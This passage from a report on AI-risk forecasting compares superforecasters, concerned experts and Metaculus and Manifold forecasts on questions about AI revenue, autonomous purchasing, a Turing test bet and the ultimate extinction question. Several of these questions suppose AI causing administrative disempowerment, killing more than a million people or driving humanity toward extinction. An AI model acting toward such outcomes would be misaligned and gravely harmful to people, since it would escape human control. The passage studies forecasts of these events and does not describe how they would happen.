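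Doubling every two years means growing by about 41% a year, or more than elevenfold in seven years. Revenue at the leading laboratories has grown much faster. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025 (Sherwood News, *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*, 2026). It had passed $40 billion by August 2026 (*The Business Times*, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*, 2026). Anthropic's passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to one unnamed source (Reuters, *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, 2026). Annualised revenue is usually a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year, so it can exceed what a fast-growing company actually earns in that year.

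None of these figures settles VL30. The four market research companies each decide which products count as deep learning and whether to include the chips that laboratories buy. VL30 resolves yes if just one company's figures meet its criteria, so the broadest definition could decide the answer. A company could also change its definition between reports, making its figures appear to rise or fall suddenly.

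Because VL30 requires revenue to double in every period, it can resolve no even when growth is very fast. If revenue rose tenfold in three years and then by 90% over the next two, it would be 19 times as high as at the start, compared with less than six times under steady doubling, but VL30 would still resolve no. That answer would mislead someone who wanted to know whether AI was attracting enormous sums of money.

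The superforecasters gave VL30 a 33% chance and the experts 17%, so a yes would favour the superforecasters by about 2 to 1. As with the adversarial collaboration's questions about reliable coding and new mathematics, the skeptics were more confident of rapid progress. The average skeptic said that a yes would multiply their estimate by 2.5, compared with 1.2 for the average expert.

### Shopping and a very long interview

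The expert who proposed EX30 wanted to know whether AI would make purchases on its own worth more than $1 million a year, for example by booking flights or managing inventories. That is very little for a large retailer, and automatic reordering may have passed it before the interview, depending on what counts as AI. The question writers replaced it with three alternatives:

- An executive of a company that makes or sells goods, with annual revenue of at least $500 million, states that AI performs at least 40% of its purchasing work autonomously.
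- In a representative survey of chief executives, S&P 500 companies on average complete 10% of their purchasing without direct human involvement.
- AI products designed to make complex, novel purchasing decisions autonomously bring in at least $10 billion or have at least a million users.

The first alternative needs only one executive to make the claim, and nobody has to check it. According to the paper, 1,922 public companies had sales of at least $1 billion in 2013, so thousands of executives could resolve the question with an exaggerated remark. The second would require someone to organise a survey.

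The third question, EX30, can't be judged until someone publishes a clear case. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, could shop on a user's behalf when it launched in July 2025, but OpenAI had trained it to ask for permission before buying anything. A judge would have to decide whether a user's final click makes the purchase less than autonomous, and whether ordering a week's groceries is complex or novel. The answer would matter little to the superforecasters, whose average factor after a yes was 1.0, but more to the experts, whose average was 1.6.

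The Turing test bet has the opposite problem, because its criteria are precise but hard to carry out. In each trial, three judges each interview a computer and three humans by text, spending two hours on each, for a total of 24 hours of interviews. A session needs at least three trials. The question resolves yes only if the Long Now Foundation, which oversees the bet, declares Kurzweil the winner.

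AI systems have passed shorter tests. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen had people chat for five minutes with a human and a machine at the same time and then choose the human. Participants chose GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona. The bet requires two hours with a judge who knows what to look for, which is much harder, so this result is weak evidence about who will win. There is no public sign that the foundation has declared a winner, and the question's condition remains unmet. If the organisers never hold the full test, the question cannot resolve yes, even if a machine could have passed.

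### Forecasts on Metaculus and Manifold

FRI posted the ultimate question and four nearer ones on Metaculus and Manifold in August 2024. No reading in this table is later than November 2025, so none includes reactions to the incidents of 2026:

| Question | Superforecasters, 2023 | Concerned experts, 2023 | Platform forecast | Forecasters | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimate question (U) | 0.25% | 17% | 2% (Metaculus) | 76 | October 2025 |
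| CX30 | 16% | 37% | 7.9% (Metaculus) | 16 | January 2025 |
| VL30 | 33% | 17% | 40% (Metaculus) | 29 | November 2025 |
| ZA50 | 38% | 54% | 70% (Metaculus) | 12 | October 2024 |
| ZA50 | 38% | 54% | 66% (Manifold) | 8 | May 2025 |

The nearer questions in the table attracted between eight and 29 people each, which supports FRI's suspicion that long technical questions wouldn't be popular. Having so few forecasters also makes the forecasts unstable. On Metaculus' *Between 2023 and 2030, will revenue from deep learning double every two years* (2024), the forecast changed by 20 points in one week.

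The forecast for Metaculus' version of CX30, *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment*, was below both camps' averages, with a displayed range of 3% to 23%. Some of the difference could be because the Metaculus forecast covered about a year and a half less time than the July 2023 survey.

CX50 isn't in the table because the Metaculus version is a different question. It assumes that AI has killed more than a million people and covers only whether the response will be insufficient, whereas FRI's original requires both. By October 2025, 34 people had given the Metaculus version an 80% chance. The superforecasters' 6% was for both parts together, so comparing the two figures directly would make the groups seem to disagree enormously. If the superforecasters agreed that an insufficient response was 80% likely after such deaths, their 6% would imply a 7.5% chance of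 the deaths, ignoring the condition that no human intended them.

The low forecast for the ultimate question also hides disagreement. When 44 people had answered Metaculus' *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals* (lbiii, 2024), the median was 1% but the mean was 19.1%, roughly what would result if eight of them said 99% and the other 36 said 1%. By October 2025, the forecast stood at 2%, but 32 more people had joined by then, so the rise could come entirely from the newcomers' forecasts, without anyone having changed their mind.

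### Have the camps changed their estimates?

The only known changes in estimates since the two studies were among the superforecasters, and they came before most of these events. In the supplementary survey that added CX50 and HB30, two of the eight changed their estimates slightly, which moved the group's average from 0.25% to 0.26%. In the survey of February to May 2024, two made much larger increases, which helped raise the group's implied estimate to 0.94%. That survey ended before OpenAI published its report on o1 and before the incidents of 2026.

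There is no published evidence that either camp has changed its estimate of extinction since May 2024. The concerned experts in the trees study answered only once, in 2023, and nobody appears to have published a later round from the adversarial collaboration.

McCaslin and colleagues suggest surveying the participants again once questions begin to resolve in 2030. That may be too late for ZD30, because if its third condition was met in September 2024, the participants' answers would also reflect six years of other news.

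The Hugging Face attack shows the same difficulty over a shorter period. In late 2026, researchers could ask both camps for their current estimates and what they thought of the attack, but the participants would have to remember what they had believed at the start of July. The superforecasters' most recent recorded estimates were made more than two years before then, and the concerned experts' about three years before.
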